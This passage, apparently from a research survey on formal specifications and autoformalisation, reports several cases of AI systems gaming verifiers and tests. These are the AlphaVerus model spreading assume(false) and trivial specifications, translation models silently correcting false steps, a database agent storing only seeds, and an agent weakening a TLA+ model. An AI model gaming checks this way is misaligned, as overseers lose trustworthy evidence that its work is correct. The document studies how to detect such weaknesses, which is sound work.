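The full specification for sorting requires the output to be in order and to be a rearrangement of the input. These three versions look much like it, but each lets wrong programs through:

```lean
def OrderOnly (f : List Nat → List Nat) : Prop :=
  ∀ xs : List Nat, List.Pairwise (· ≤ ·) (f xs)

def NoInputs (f : List Nat → List Nat) : Prop :=
  ∀ xs : List Nat, xs.length < 0 →
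    List.Pairwise (· ≤ ·) (f xs) ∧ List.Perm (f xs) xs

def EasyInputs (f : List Nat → List Nat) : Prop :=
  ∀ xs : List Nat, List.Pairwise (· ≤ ·) xs →
    List.Pairwise (· ≤ ·) (f xs) ∧ List.Perm (f xs) xs
```

`OrderOnly` lacks the rearrangement clause, so a function that always returns the empty list satisfies it. Lahiri gives a real case of the same kind. GPT-4 had written a Dafny specification for a function that finds the elements two arrays share, and expert reviewers had labelled it "strong". One clause ruled out duplicates in the result. The other, slightly simplified, was:

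```dafny
ensures forall x :: x in r ==> x in a && x in b
```

This requires every element of the result `r` to be in both arrays, but it doesn't require `r` to contain every element the arrays share. The empty list therefore satisfies both clauses. Replacing the implication `==>` with the equivalence `<==>` fixes this.

`NoInputs` has a precondition, the part before the arrow, that no list can meet. Somebody who wanted to exclude empty lists might write `xs.length < 0` when they meant `0 < xs.length`. No list has a negative length, so every function satisfies this specification and a proof takes one line. Cornish, Ghinassi and colleagues (2026), in *FaithformBench*, found an AI system making an assumption impossible in a less obvious way. They took a correct piece of reasoning, that if 3^x = 5 then 3^(x+2) = 45, and changed the 45 to 51. Kimina, a model trained to translate mathematics into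 Lean, produced a statement equivalent to this:

```lean
example (x : ℕ) (h : 3^x = 5) : 3^(x+2) = 51
```

Because x is a natural number, 3^x can only be 1, 3, 9 and so on, so the assumption `h` is never true and the false claim follows from it. If x were a real number (about 1.46), the claim would be false and unprovable. Kimina did make x a real number when Cornish and colleagues gave it the original version with 45.

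`EasyInputs` covers only lists that are already in order, so a function that returns its input unchanged satisfies it. The specification is weak but not vacuous, because a function that always returns the empty list fails on the list 1, 2. Mathematicians have met the same problem with AI-written proofs. Lorica (2026), in *One question I'd ask every team building agents*, describes a comparison of OpenAI's written proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid motion, with its Lean version. The Lean version needed a stronger assumption at one point, so it proved a weaker result.

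A specification can also include a clause that is always true, as in Dafny's sorting tutorial, where the order clause had no effect on a whole array. *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) shows how easily this happens with the theorem that a continuous function on a compact set reaches a maximum. The correct version states that there is a point x such that, for every point y, f(y) ≤ f(x). Swapping the two phrases gives "for every y there is some x with f(y) ≤ f(x)", which is trivially true because x can be y.

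### Cheating inside the proof is easier to catch

A proof can also be incomplete. In Lean, the word `sorry` stands in for a missing proof, and an author can add whatever is hard to prove as an axiom. In Verus, the line `assume(false)` tells the verifier to assume a contradiction. Anything follows from a contradiction, so the rest of the program then verifies automatically. Developers use these features while a proof is unfinished.

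Logically, `assume(false)` has much the same effect as the impossible precondition in `NoInputs`. But a strict checker can reject every `assume(false)`, every `sorry` and every unapproved axiom without information about the program's purpose. It can't reject all preconditions, because binary search and many other programs need them. To see that `xs.length < 0` is a mistake, someone has to compare it with the program's purpose, or at least check whether any input can meet it.

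### Why accepted proofs reward weak statements

Suppose a model writes both specifications and proofs, and training rewards it for each proof the checker accepts. If it can prove 20% of full specifications and all weak ones, writing weak ones earns five times the reward. The model can learn to do this without intending to deceive, because training reinforces whatever the checker accepts. Tolmach and Klaus write that such an agent has an incentive to weaken the statement when it should be looking for the bug.

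In *AlphaVerus*, Aggarwal, Parno and Welleck (2024) had a Llama model translate Dafny programs, including their specifications, into Verus. Accepted translations became examples in the model's prompts for the next round, so the system improved without any change to the model's weights. In a trial on 100 programs, Aggarwal and colleagues removed the filters that normally discard bad translations. At first a single program used `assume(false)`, but it then served as an example, and soon the model was using the trick everywhere. When they blocked it, the model turned to trivial specifications and to rarer debugging features, such as one that allows infinite loops, so that a program could avoid returning a wrong answer by never finishing.

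Even requiring a formal statement to compile can change its meaning. *LeanSide* (2026) describes a system that translates students' proofs into Lean, one step at a time. The system prompted the model to preserve the student's meaning even when the student was wrong. Experts judged that the system had misrepresented 22 of 117 incorrect steps, compared with 18 of 1,038 correct ones. In a dozen cases the student had made a small slip, such as multiplying matrices of incompatible sizes. Lean rejects such a product as meaningless, so the system kept revising the statement until Lean accepted it, and in doing so corrected the student's mistake.

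Cornish and colleagues call this *silent correction* and devised a way to measure it without human translations to compare against:

1. Take 12,784 steps from mathematical arguments that experts had marked as free of errors.
2. Have a language model change each step slightly so that it becomes false. A panel of three models judged that 97.8% of the changes succeeded.
3. Have the system under test translate both versions into Lean.
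4. Have an AI prover try to prove and to refute each translation. If it proves the translation of a false step, the system has silently corrected the step.

All four specialised translation models often made silent corrections. Goedel, the best of them at translating correct steps, also had the highest rate of silent correction on the three harder problem sets. Cornish and colleagues think silent correction is probably a side effect of training models to produce provable Lean. Four general-purpose models, including Claude Opus 4.7, had lower rates, but they are also much larger, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of that training.

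The test can miss other errors. A system that turned every correct step into 0 = 0 and every incorrect one into 0 = 1 would get a perfect score, although its translations would be useless.

Lean's comparator procedure stops an AI system from weakening the statement, but the system may still exploit a weakness that a person left in it.

### The database that stopped storing data

An AI agent exploited a similar gap in its tests, with no proof involved, when it sped up a database by no longer storing the data. In *The Time is Here for Just-in-Time Systems*, Liu, Krentsel and colleagues (2026) had AI agents write key-value stores, which are simple databases that save a value under a key and return it on request. After about a dozen rounds with no progress, one store suddenly became much faster. A reviewer, surprised by the gain, read the code and found a random-number generator in the part that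 handled reads.

The benchmark computed each value from its key and a 16-byte seed. The agent had noticed this, so its store kept only the seed for each key and recomputed the value on each read. Every answer matched, and the store passed its correctness tests. On another benchmark, whose keys were whole numbers with almost no gaps, an agent used each key directly as a position in an array. That store would have returned wrong results for most real sets of keys.

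*Reality Is the Final Verifier* (Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) attributes the first trick to predictable test values and to requirements that did not say the store must keep whatever values its users supply. But the sample requirements that Liu and colleagues print do include a rule that a read returns the last value written. Nobody could prove that rule for arbitrary 100-byte values if the store keeps only 16 bytes of each. An attempted proof would have exposed the trick, unless its assumptions limited the values to those the benchmark generates, which is the mistake in `EasyInputs`.

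Liu and colleagues recommend adding hidden randomness to the test values and restarting the store during tests. They also use an auditing agent that inspects the code for such tricks every few rounds and adds tests to rule them out.

### Checking whether each part of the specification matters

Hardware engineers developed systematic checks for vacuity in the 1990s. They used model checkers, programs that examine every state a design can reach, to test properties such as "whenever a request arrives, the system eventually serves it". A design in which no request ever arrives has this property too. Ilan Beer and colleagues at IBM showed how to detect such empty successes in *Efficient Detection of Vacuity in ACTL Formulas* (1997). The basic method has three steps:

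1. Check that the design has the property.
2. Replace one part of the property with something harder to satisfy. For example, replace "the system eventually serves it" with "false". The new property is true only if no request ever arrives.
3. Check the new property. If it also passes, the part that was replaced made no difference to the result.

Beer and colleagues reported that about 20% of properties typically passed vacuously in the first runs on a new hardware design, and that these cases always pointed to a real problem in the design, its specification or its assumed environment. Orna Kupferman and Moshe Vardi extended the method in 1999 to a much larger class of properties and to every part of a property. Checking the request example this way takes four extra runs. A later paper, *Vacuity in practice*, by Shoham Ben-David (also an author of the 1997 paper), Copty and colleagues, notes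 that engineers did not regard every vacuity found in practical applications as a problem, and that some of the more thorough checks take a long time to run.

For `NoInputs`, the check replaces both postconditions with "false". The proof still succeeds for every function, which shows that the specification is vacuous. The check would also flag the order clause in Dafny's tutorial, which stays true for a whole array when "false" replaces the comparison between numbers.

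The check is less reliable for `OrderOnly` because its result depends on the implementation. If the function always returns the empty list, there are no pairs of numbers to compare, so the harder clause passes and the check gives a warning. If the function always returns 1, 2, the harder clause fails and the check gives no warning, although the function is just as wrong and the specification is still missing a clause.

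A simpler test is to prove that at least one input meets the assumptions. This is impossible for `NoInputs`, because no list has a length below zero, and for the assumption that 3^x = 5 for a natural number x. `EasyInputs` passes because the list 1, 2, 3 meets its precondition. To discover that this precondition is too strict, someone has to choose ordinary inputs in advance and check whether the precondition allows them. The list 3, 1, 2 would be enough to reveal the problem.

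### Changing the outputs or the code

*A Framework for Inherent Vacuity* describes vacuity checking as making small changes, called mutations, to the specification. Mutating something other than the specification can reveal what the specification leaves out.

Lahiri describes a method that mutates expected outputs and needs no implementation. A tool takes a test with a known answer, replaces the answer with a wrong one, and asks whether the specification rejects it. The share of wrong answers that it rejects measures its *completeness*. For the input 3, 1, 2, the right output is 1, 2, 3, and four wrong ones might be:

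| Wrong output | Full specification | `OrderOnly` |
|---|---|---|
| the empty list | rejects | accepts |
| 1, 2 | rejects | accepts |
| 1, 2, 2 | rejects | accepts |
| 1, 3, 2 | rejects | rejects |

`OrderOnly` therefore scores 25%. This method also revealed the missing half of the "strong" Dafny specification, two other specifications that people had mislabelled, and two that copying errors had made inconsistent. The score depends on the tests and the wrong answers chosen. Lahiri says the wrong answers should resemble mistakes that people and AI systems make, which is hard to arrange.

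Mutating the code works similarly. In the insertion sort from the first section, one line puts x in front of y and the rest of the list. If a tool changes this line to drop y, the function loses numbers. For example, it returns 1, 3 when given 3, 1, 2. Its output is still in order, so the altered code satisfies `OrderOnly` but not the full specification. Under `EasyInputs`, the branch that moves x further down the list never runs, so a tool could replace it with anything and the code would still satisfy the specification.

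Code mutation results need interpretation. If the tool changes `≤` to `<` in the same function, the code still satisfies the full specification, because the change affects only equal numbers and the output stays the same. If a proof of altered code fails, the specification may have ruled the code out, or the prover may not have found the proof.

Wrong answers can also serve as training data. *AUXSPEC* (Wang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) trained models to write Lean specifications for programming exercises. Each specification had to come with a version that Lean could run on test cases, including invalid inputs and valid inputs with wrong outputs. A model earned the reward only if its specification accepted the right cases and rejected the wrong ones, and other language models approved it. These judges also rejected specifications that merely restated an algorithm, because any mistake in the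 algorithm would carry over to the specification. Models earned no reward for making specifications easy to prove.

When Wang and colleagues built their training data, they fixed the test cases first and froze each part of an exercise once it had passed. A model that was repairing the code could not weaken a specification it had already finished. (An agent that maintains existing software faces the same temptation if it can edit the old specification.)

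Wang and colleagues tried to prove that the runnable version of the specification agreed with the original for all 3,037 exercises. These attempts exposed mistakes in 31 exercises that had passed every test and judge. People then reviewed 300 exercises in full and still found errors in 21. In nine of the 300, both versions of the specification contained the same misunderstanding, so a proof that they agreed could not reveal it.

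### Searching for a wrong program that verifies

The most direct check is to try to satisfy the specification with a trivial program, such as one that returns an empty array. Aggarwal and colleagues prompted a language model, which they call an exploit model, to do this for each specification. The model made 32 attempts per specification, and if any of them verified, the system discarded the translation.

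They also used two simpler filters. One searched the text for `assume(false)`, trivial preconditions and similar tricks. The other was a language model that compared each translation with the original Dafny program. After filtering, the system had 247 accepted translations from 562 starting programs, and 579 exploits. The system added verified exploits to the exploit model's prompts, so the attacks could improve along with the translations.

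This search works on all three weak versions of the sorting specification. A program that returns the empty list satisfies `OrderOnly`, one that returns its input satisfies `EasyInputs`, and any program satisfies `NoInputs`. The search would also find the program that copies its input and satisfies lean-zip's round-trip theorem. It raises false alarms when the right program is trivial, and an unsuccessful search doesn't prove that the specification is strong.

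| Check | `OrderOnly` | `NoInputs` | `EasyInputs` |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace parts of the specification | Only with some implementations | Yes | Not if the code relies on sorted input |
| Prove that some input meets the assumptions | No | Yes | Only if someone chooses an unsorted example |
| Mutate expected outputs | Yes | Yes | Only if the tests include an unsorted list |
| Mutate the code | Yes | Yes | Yes |
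| Search for a trivial program | Yes | Yes | Yes |

"Yes" means that the check can expose the weakness, provided the tool tries a suitable change or program.

### Requirements that nobody stated

All these checks compare the specification with something people or models have already supplied, such as its own clauses, expected outputs, or a judgement that some program is wrong. If nobody has thought of a requirement, it is missing from those too.

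Suppose an office sorts customer records by postcode, and its staff rely on records with the same postcode staying in date order. The specification requires only that the postcodes be in order and that no records be lost or added. A tool could produce a program that shuffles the records within each postcode. The tool would not report this program as wrong, because it satisfies the specification. Somebody who knew the office might see the shuffled output and realise what was missing, so the tool's search can still help people discover a requirement.

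Liu and colleagues had a similar experience with memory. They gave an agent a budget of 8 GB, and the first working store it produced used 8.0 GB while idle and ran out of memory within 30 seconds of the start of the evaluation. The person who wrote the budget had assumed that any reasonable store would leave some memory free. Once the specification included a field for this, the same agent left about 15% free.

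Krentsel and colleagues argue that nobody can generally certify that a specification has no such omissions. People often recognise unacceptable behaviour only when they see it. A company might not realise that large refunds need human approval until an agent has paid one. Adding more AI reviewers doesn't solve the problem if they all work from the same incomplete documents.

Krentsel and colleagues allow an exception for narrow properties, which a specification can cover completely. For a circuit that adds two 8-bit numbers, requiring the output to equal (x + y) mod 256 specifies the correct result for all 65,536 pairs of inputs. This doesn't cover speed or power use, which would each need their own requirement. For larger systems, Krentsel and colleagues recommend releasing software to a few users first, monitoring it, and revising the requirements whenever people reject what it does.

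## How faithfully do AI models turn informal intent into specifications?

People would not need to write specifications if AI systems could produce faithful ones from a bug report, a manual or a conversation. In 2026, several groups measured how well AI systems translate ordinary language into a formal language, which is called *autoformalisation*. Success rates run from about 20% to over 90%, depending on the AI model and on how much of the intent the informal text contains.

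### 500 real software issues

*SWE-Proof* (Ma, Mikek and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing everyday programming. It uses SWE-bench Verified, a standard benchmark for coding agents, made up of 500 real GitHub issues from Python projects. The agent receives an issue's text and the project's code, and submits a patch. Hidden tests check whether the patch resolves the issue.

Ma and colleagues gave each issue a formal specification. One issue concerns Matplotlib, a plotting library that cut off parts of some histograms because it computed the plot's limits from a simplified set of points. Slightly simplified, the specification of correct limits is:

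```lean
def TightBox (verts : List (Rat × Rat)) (xmin xmax ymin ymax : Rat) : Prop :=
  (∀ v ∈ verts, xmin ≤ v.1 ∧ v.1 ≤ xmax ∧ ymin ≤ v.2 ∧ v.2 ≤ ymax) ∧
  (∃ a ∈ verts, a.1 = xmin) ∧ (∃ b ∈ verts, b.1 = xmax) ∧
  (∃ c ∈ verts, c.2 = ymin) ∧ (∃ d ∈ verts, d.2 = ymax)
```

The clause with ∀ requires every point to lie inside the box. The clauses with ∃ ("there is") require each of the four sides to have at least one point on it. Without these clauses, a box that is far too large would satisfy the specification. Each specification also comes with assumptions about the existing functions that the fix calls but does not change.

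An AI model wrote these reference specifications after seeing the correct patch, the buggy code and the tests. Each specification then had to survive a series of checks, including these:

- The corrected code had to verify, and the buggy code had to fail.
- Most small changes to the corrected code had to make verification fail.
- The formal version of the corrected code had to agree with the real code on at least 100,000 generated inputs.
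- Other AI models searched for correct code that the specification rejected and for wrong code that it accepted.

Ma and colleagues then tested Claude Opus 4.8 with three verification tools. Nagini verifies Python, while Velvet and plain Lean have their own languages. The table gives the percentage of issues whose patch passed the hidden tests. The settings without a specification needed only one run.

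| What the agent had to work with | Nagini | Velvet | Lean |
|---|---|---|---|
| The issue and the code | 85.0 | 85.0 | 85.0 |
| The same, plus a specification it wrote itself | 85.6 | 85.0 | 83.8 |
| The same as the first row, plus the places to change | 88.2 | 88.2 | 88.2 |
| The reference specification | 96.2 | 94.0 | 95.2 |

The agent gained nothing from writing its own specification, even though it could use the verifier to check its code against that specification. Giving it the reference specification raised its success rate to 95% on average. Less than half of that gain came from learning which functions to change.

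Passing the hidden tests is a fairly weak standard. For each unaided patch that passed, an AI auditor looked for a new test that the correct patch would pass and the agent's patch would fail. The auditor overturned 134 of the 425 accepted patches, almost a third, which cut the unaided success rate from 85.0% to 58.2% of the 500 issues. Some of the 134 may be harmless, because the audit counts any difference from the correct patch as an error, even on points that the issue left open.

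Ma and colleagues also gave the agent a specification in structured English, with fixed sentence patterns, and the agent passed the hidden tests on 97.8% of issues, more than with any of the formal versions. So to pass the tests, the agent needed the content of the specification more than the formal notation. The notation mattered under stricter checking. The rate for structured English fell to 80.0% under the audit, while the formal average fell by only 0.9 points when the code also had to verify. But these checks differ, because verification covers every input, while the audit can also catch differences in behaviour that the specification leaves open.

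### What was wrong with the agent's own specifications?

In a separate trial, Opus 4.8 had to write a specification from the issue and the code alone, along with an implementation that satisfied it. Three AI auditors then examined the result. On average, 56% of the specifications passed: 46.0% with Nagini, 60.0% with Velvet and 61.4% with Lean. A specification could fail for more than one reason:

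| Fault | Average share of specifications |
|---|---|
| Leaves some of the required behaviour uncovered | 42.5% |
| Rejects correct code | 13.1% |
| Accepts wrong code for a function that it does cover | 3.9% |
| Has a precondition that excludes inputs the program must handle | 3.1% |
| Makes a false assumption about an existing function | 1.9% |

Suppose an issue reports that a program loses accented letters when it saves a file and loads it again, and fixing the bug requires changing both operations. A specification that covers only saving may be exactly right about saving, and the agent can prove that its new code satisfies it, but loading can still be wrong. Mutating the code for saving would not reveal the gap, because the specification would correctly reject each mutation.

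Ma and colleagues also tested an agent that was told which functions to change and asked to write its own specification. It succeeded on 91% of issues on average, compared with 88.2% for an agent that had the same information but wrote no specification. The first agent also faced a stricter test, because its code had to verify as well as match the patch. The difference is only about 15 issues, but it suggests that the agent's specifications become useful once it knows what they should cover.

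When the agent's patch failed the hidden tests, 92% of its specifications failed the audit, compared with 51% when the patch passed. The agent therefore often got the code right without getting the specification right. The faulty specifications may not have caused the failed patches, since a confusing issue could cause both.

The reference specifications came from models that had seen the correct patch, so the rise to 95% partly reflects knowledge of the answer. A screening step rejected specifications that revealed the fix, but even one that reveals no code can settle questions that the issue left open. A person who knows what they want could supply the same kind of information, although nobody in this study did. The auditors were also AI models, and Ma and colleagues describe their verdicts as evidence rather than proof.

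### Exercises that state the whole task

Programming contests remove much of the uncertainty, because each problem must state the permitted inputs and the required output. *Verus-SpecGym* (Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues, 2026) turned 581 problems from the contest site Codeforces into specification exercises for Verus. It ran each specification on the site's official tests and on "hacks", inputs that competitors devised to break each other's programs.

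They illustrate the possible mistakes with binary search, where the task is to find the first position of a number in a sorted list, or to return −1 if the number is absent:

| Mistake in the specification | Consequence |
|---|---|
| The precondition requires each number to be larger than the one before | It rejects valid lists that contain repeats |
| The precondition checks only the length of the list | It accepts unsorted lists |
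| The postcondition has no case for an absent number | It rejects the correct answer −1 |
| The postcondition allows any position that holds the number | It accepts a position that is not the first |

Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote specifications that passed every test for 77.8% of the problems, GPT-5.3-Codex for 57.8% and Claude Opus 4.6 for 51.1%. Kimi K2.6, the best of three open-weight models, scored 25.5%. Each agent had at most 75 minutes and $2.50 per problem, so a larger budget might have raised the scores. GPT-5.3-Codex would have scored 77% if Agarwal and colleagues had tested only valid inputs and correct outputs. Nearly a fifth of its specifications therefore accepted everything they should but also something they should have rejected.

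GPT-5.3-Codex could often solve programming problems that it had failed to specify correctly. Agarwal and colleagues looked at 187 problems for which the model had written a faulty specification, all with a single correct answer for each input, and found that it wrote a working Python program for 153 of them. One likely reason is that a specification has to rule out invalid inputs and wrong answers, which a contest program never has to recognise. The model was also unreliable at reviewing specifications, approving 49 of 191 faulty ones that it had written itself.

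Training can improve the scores a lot. In the AUXSPEC project, Wang and colleagues counted a problem as solved if at least one of four attempts succeeded. On the project's own test, Qwen3.8-27B rose from 14.3% to 84.3%, higher than every frontier model they tried, and the smaller Qwen3.5-9B rose from 0.7% to 82.7%. Both reached 90.5% on Verina, a separate benchmark. The low starting scores suggest that the models were partly learning the required Lean format. The training also needs right and wrong answers. Coding exercises come with a reference solution that can generate them, but a new product does not.

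Models have improved since an older comparison, *Talk is Cheap, Logic is Hard* (Prasetya, Kifetew and Prandi, 2026), which asked 24 models for preconditions and postcondition checks for 40 small programs. The newest proprietary model tested was Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The models did better on preconditions than on postconditions, and none got all the tasks right.

### Describing systems that already exist

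Some specifications must describe a whole system, including what happens when several computers or threads act at once. Engineers often write these in TLA+, a language that describes a system as a set of variables and the steps that can change them. They add invariants, which are properties that must be true in every state. A model checker then searches the reachable states for violations.

*SysMoBench* (Cheng, Tang and colleagues, 2025) tests how well AI models write TLA+ descriptions of eleven real systems from their source code. It compares each description with recordings of the real system. If an action changes one state into another in a recording, the same action in the description must be able to make the same change. The models did well on small components such as a spinlock, a simple lock that lets only one thread proceed at a time. They struggled with larger systems such as implementations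 of Raft, a protocol that keeps copies of data on several computers consistent.

*Executable JavaScript as a Checkable Specification Language* (2026) reports that frontier models averaged nearly 100% on syntax, about 46% on matching the recordings and 41% on the invariants in this benchmark. They tended to describe the textbook version of the protocol instead of the one the code implements. The system's users would learn little about the software they run from a proof about such a description.

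Even so, model-written specifications can help find bugs. Cheng, Su and colleagues (2026) had agents running Claude Opus 4.8 write TLA+ specifications for 48 open-source systems without human help. Their system, Specula, found 249 bugs, 207 of them new. The researchers have reported 89, of which developers have confirmed 68 and fixed 24. Specula reproduces each bug in the real code before counting it, so a wrong specification alone cannot add to the total.

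The agents infer the invariants from code, documentation, tests, bug reports and the change history, and they have to cite evidence for each one. In Raft, a server normally treats an entry as committed only once a majority of servers have stored it durably. The agents found that the MongoDB database can be configured to report an entry as committed when a majority hold it only in memory. The change history showed that the developers had chosen this to save time, so the agents wrote a weaker invariant.

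The agents also tended to cheat when a description failed to match a recording. While repairing a description of Kudu, another system based on Raft, an agent let a server overwrite the end of its log unconditionally. The description then matched the recording but allowed a delayed message to delete a committed entry. Checking the invariants exposed the mistake. Specula therefore requires every description to match the recordings and satisfy the invariants.

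An incomplete specification is still useful for finding bugs. If the agents miss an invariant, they miss some bugs, but the ones they find are still real. Incompleteness is a bigger problem when the specification is used to guarantee correctness, because nobody learns that the guarantee doesn't cover the missing property. Specula's results are therefore good evidence that model-written specifications are useful, but much weaker evidence that they are complete.

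### Why code, tests and documents help only so far

A model can consult existing code to work out what the user intended. But Prasetya and colleagues point out that specifications extracted from code may inherit its bugs, and the ones lf-lean generates do. In MongoDB's case, the agents could tell that a departure from Raft was deliberate and not a bug only because the developers had recorded their decision.

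Tests are closer to a statement of intent, but they cover only some inputs. Prasetya and colleagues wrote tests by hand that exercised every branch of their 40 programs. Adding automatically generated tests exposed wrong conditions that had passed the handwritten tests.

Documents can describe behaviour in general, but ordinary language is ambiguous. *Faithful Autoformalization of Natural Language Assertions* (2026) gives the example of "positive", which people sometimes use to include zero and sometimes don't. Writers also leave out assumptions that they expect readers to supply. *AIProver* (2026) warns that a model has to recover this missing content and can fill it in incorrectly without any sign of the error. Translating formal statements into ordinary language is more reliable, because a formal statement already contains all its assumptions.

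No program can determine whether a translation is right just by comparing the two texts. *Symbolic Informalization* (2026) explains that this would require a formal definition of the informal language, and none exists. AI judges can compare the texts, but they also make mistakes. In spring 2026 Meta announced that it had translated 26 mathematics textbooks into about 45,000 verified Lean declarations, with other AI systems doing most of the checking for faithfulness. One member of the Lean community examined a book in which Meta claimed to have formalised 56% of the target statements, and could not find any accurate formalisations.

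### A theorem about ambiguity

That episode appears in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026). The paper also proves that no algorithm can always either translate a mathematical text faithfully into a formal language or recognise that the text has no faithful translation.

Their argument uses definitions that may refer to nothing. Suppose a textbook defines N as the smallest natural number n for which x + y = n has no solution in natural numbers. It sets r = 1/(N + 1) and remarks that (r + 1)² = r² + 2r + 1. The remark looks trivial, but N does not exist, because x = n and y = 0 is always a solution. An AI system might nevertheless translate the passage like this:

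```lean
noncomputable def N : ℕ := sInf {n : ℕ | ∀ x y : ℕ, x + y ≠ n}

noncomputable def r : ℚ := 1 / (N + 1)

theorem square_of_r : (r + 1)^2 = r^2 + 2*r + 1 := by ring
```

Lean accepts this. The function `sInf` returns the smallest member of a set of natural numbers, but returns 0 if the set is empty. Lean therefore takes N to be 0 and r to be 1, although the textbook defined neither number.

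In this example a reader can see that N does not exist. But the definition might use any polynomial equation with whole-number coefficients, and the question is then whether there is an n for which the equation has no solution. Bastounis and colleagues prove that with nine or more unknowns, no algorithm can answer this question in every case, even with the help of a hypothetical device that could tell whether any given program ever stops. They then construct progressively harder versions by adding more layers of "for every" and "there is". This is the basis for their informal claim that faithful autoformalisation is "harder than any computational problem".

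The theorem rules out a translator that always answers and is always right. It doesn't show how often a translator will fail on ordinary requirements, and it doesn't rule out one that sometimes asks a question or declines to answer. Human translators face the same undecidable cases. The ambiguity in the theorem differs from the kind that causes most trouble in software. Whether N exists is a mathematical fact that may be impossible to determine, but a client can explain what they meant by "positive" in a request.

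The example is more useful in practice than the theorem because it shows that default values can hide a missing case. A better translation would include an explicit assumption that N exists, which a reviewer could question.

The Lean version of OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof needs a stronger assumption than the written proof at one point. Bastounis and colleagues show that the two differ in other ways too. These differences matter to mathematicians who want to rely on the written argument, but they matter less for verified software, where nobody needs a written proof and only the statement has to be faithful.

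### How quickly do the scores date?

*Beyond Compilation* (Zhang, Gallardo Candela et al., 2026) compared models from different generations on 227 statements from university mathematics textbooks. An agent built on GPT-5.2 produced Lean that compiled for 87.2% of the statements, but two AI judges accepted the Lean as faithful for only 57.7% of them. Human reviewers agreed with 54 of the judges' 67 rejections.

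One of the rejected translations concerned a set of matrices that is closed under products and inverses and must therefore contain the identity matrix. In Mathlib, the inverse of a matrix that has no inverse is zero by default, so a set that contains only the zero matrix meets the assumptions of the Lean version but doesn't contain the identity.

Access to Lean's error messages raised the compile rate of statements by an average of 49 percentage points, but the share that the judges accepted rose by only 27. The agent often got its Lean to compile without making it faithful.

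Newer models did far better. Without any tools, GPT-5.2 had about 21% of its translations accepted, while GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 each had 83% accepted. GPT-5.2 was the only judge. Two other AI reviewers examined the 54 translations by the newer models that compiled but that GPT-5.2 rejected. They classified only four as translation errors and attributed most of the others to mistakes by the judge.

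Zhang and colleagues explain why the judge's mistakes come to dominate. Let *e* be the share of compiling translations that are wrong, *m* the share of wrong ones that the judge accepts, and *f* the share of right ones that it rejects. Then:

```text
share of rejections that are real errors = e(1 − m) / (e(1 − m) + (1 − e)f)
```

If *m* and *f* are both 10%, then 79% of the judge's rejections are real errors when a model gets 30% of its translations wrong, but only 8% are when the model gets 1% wrong. A judge that was accurate enough to evaluate GPT-5.2 can therefore make a much better model look worse than it is.

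The newer models may be less accurate than this suggests. Nobody reviewed the translations that the judge accepted, and the textbooks are public, so the models may have seen them in training. Opus 5.5 was also one of the reviewers, so it assessed its own work. Other texts remain difficult. In *Theory-Scale Auto-Formalization of Logic for Computer Science* (2026), the best models, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Kimi K2.7, correctly formalised only 20.3% of the items. Items that referred to a figure or used informal notation were the hardest.

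The software results for Opus 4.6, GPT-5.3-Codex and Opus 4.8 probably understate what current models can do. Better models may learn to find all the functions that an issue affects, which would remove the main fault in Opus 4.8's specifications. But many software requests leave out requirements, unlike a textbook theorem, which contains nearly everything needed to translate it. For example, office staff may rely on records with the same postcode staying in date order. If they have never told anyone, even a better model can learn of this requirement only by asking them.

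## Can people tell a right specification from a wrong one?

A person eventually has to judge whether a specification is right, no matter who or what wrote it. Several groups have tested how well people do this. In most of the experiments, the researchers decided in advance what each specification should mean, so it was objectively right or wrong. Accuracy was generally low, and people were often as confident in their wrong answers as in their correct ones.

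### Rules for a robot playing capture the flag

Engineers often claim that formal rules make a robot's behaviour understandable to people. In *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) found 25 papers that made this claim about temporal logics, formal languages for describing how things change over time. None of the papers had tested the claim on anyone but their own authors.

Siu and colleagues then ran a test with 62 adults, most of them from the general public and 13 of them familiar with formal methods. The participants judged specifications for a robot that plays capture the flag on a grid. To win, the robot must reach a flag and bring it home without running into an opponent. A specification was valid only if every plan that satisfied it would win. An invented example, simpler than most of those in the study, shows why this is hard to judge:

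```text
eventually[0,20] at_flag
and eventually[0,20] at_home
and always[0,20] not near_opponent
```

The numbers are time limits, so the robot must be at the flag at some moment between 0 and 20, and at home at some moment in the same period. A robot that fetches the flag and returns satisfies all three lines and wins. But a robot that starts at home has already satisfied the second line, so it can walk to the flag and stay there. The specification is invalid because it doesn't require the robot to be at home *after* it has been at the flag.

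Each participant judged 30 specifications. For each one, they could answer that it was valid, that no plan could satisfy it, or that some plan would satisfy it but still lose. The average score was 45%, with a standard deviation of 20 points. Half the specifications in the pool were valid, so answering "valid" every time would have scored about 50%.

Participants tended to approve specifications, so they were usually right about valid ones and usually wrong about those that let the robot lose. Siu and colleagues suggest that people may have stopped checking once they found one winning plan. That habit is a serious problem for oversight, because a weak specification always allows some good behaviour as well as bad.

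Participants saw some specifications as formulas, some as indented English and some as decision trees. They preferred the English but were no more accurate with it, so unfamiliar symbols do not explain the result. Participants familiar with formal methods did slightly better, but they were very confident whether they were right or wrong.

How a specification is displayed can matter for other tasks. In *Experimental Comparison of the Comprehensibility of a UML-based Formal Specification*, Razali, Snook and colleagues found that 41 students understood a formal specification faster when it combined diagrams with text. The study did not measure whether the students noticed when a specification was wrong.

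### Does it help to make people work through examples?

*STL: Still Tricky Logic* (Hurley, Paleja and colleagues, 2024) tested a teaching method on 55 people, again mostly from the general public. In the game they were given, a robot had to reach a target within 30 steps without coming within one square of an opponent. Before calling a specification valid, participants in two of the three groups had to draw three plans that satisfied it and won the game. Before calling it invalid, they had to draw one plan that satisfied it and lost. One of these two groups also had software that rejected any plan that broke the specification.

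| Group | Accuracy | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| No drawing | 62% | 20 minutes |
| Drawing, no feedback | 66% | 36 minutes |
| Drawing with feedback | 67% | 40 minutes |

There were only two possible answers this time, so guessing would score 50%. The differences in accuracy between the groups were not statistically significant, even though drawing roughly doubled the time people spent. Each group had only about 15 people after the researchers excluded those who gave up, so the experiment could easily have missed an improvement of ten points.

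In the group without feedback, about a third of the plans people drew broke the specification they were meant to satisfy. When a specification was invalid, people who wrongly approved it were *more* likely to have drawn plans that obeyed it than people who rightly rejected it. So some people understood the rules but thought only of good plans, and others reached the right answer from a plan the rules did not allow. One participant described a better approach: "I imagined my robot was 'suicidal' and was trying to get tagged."

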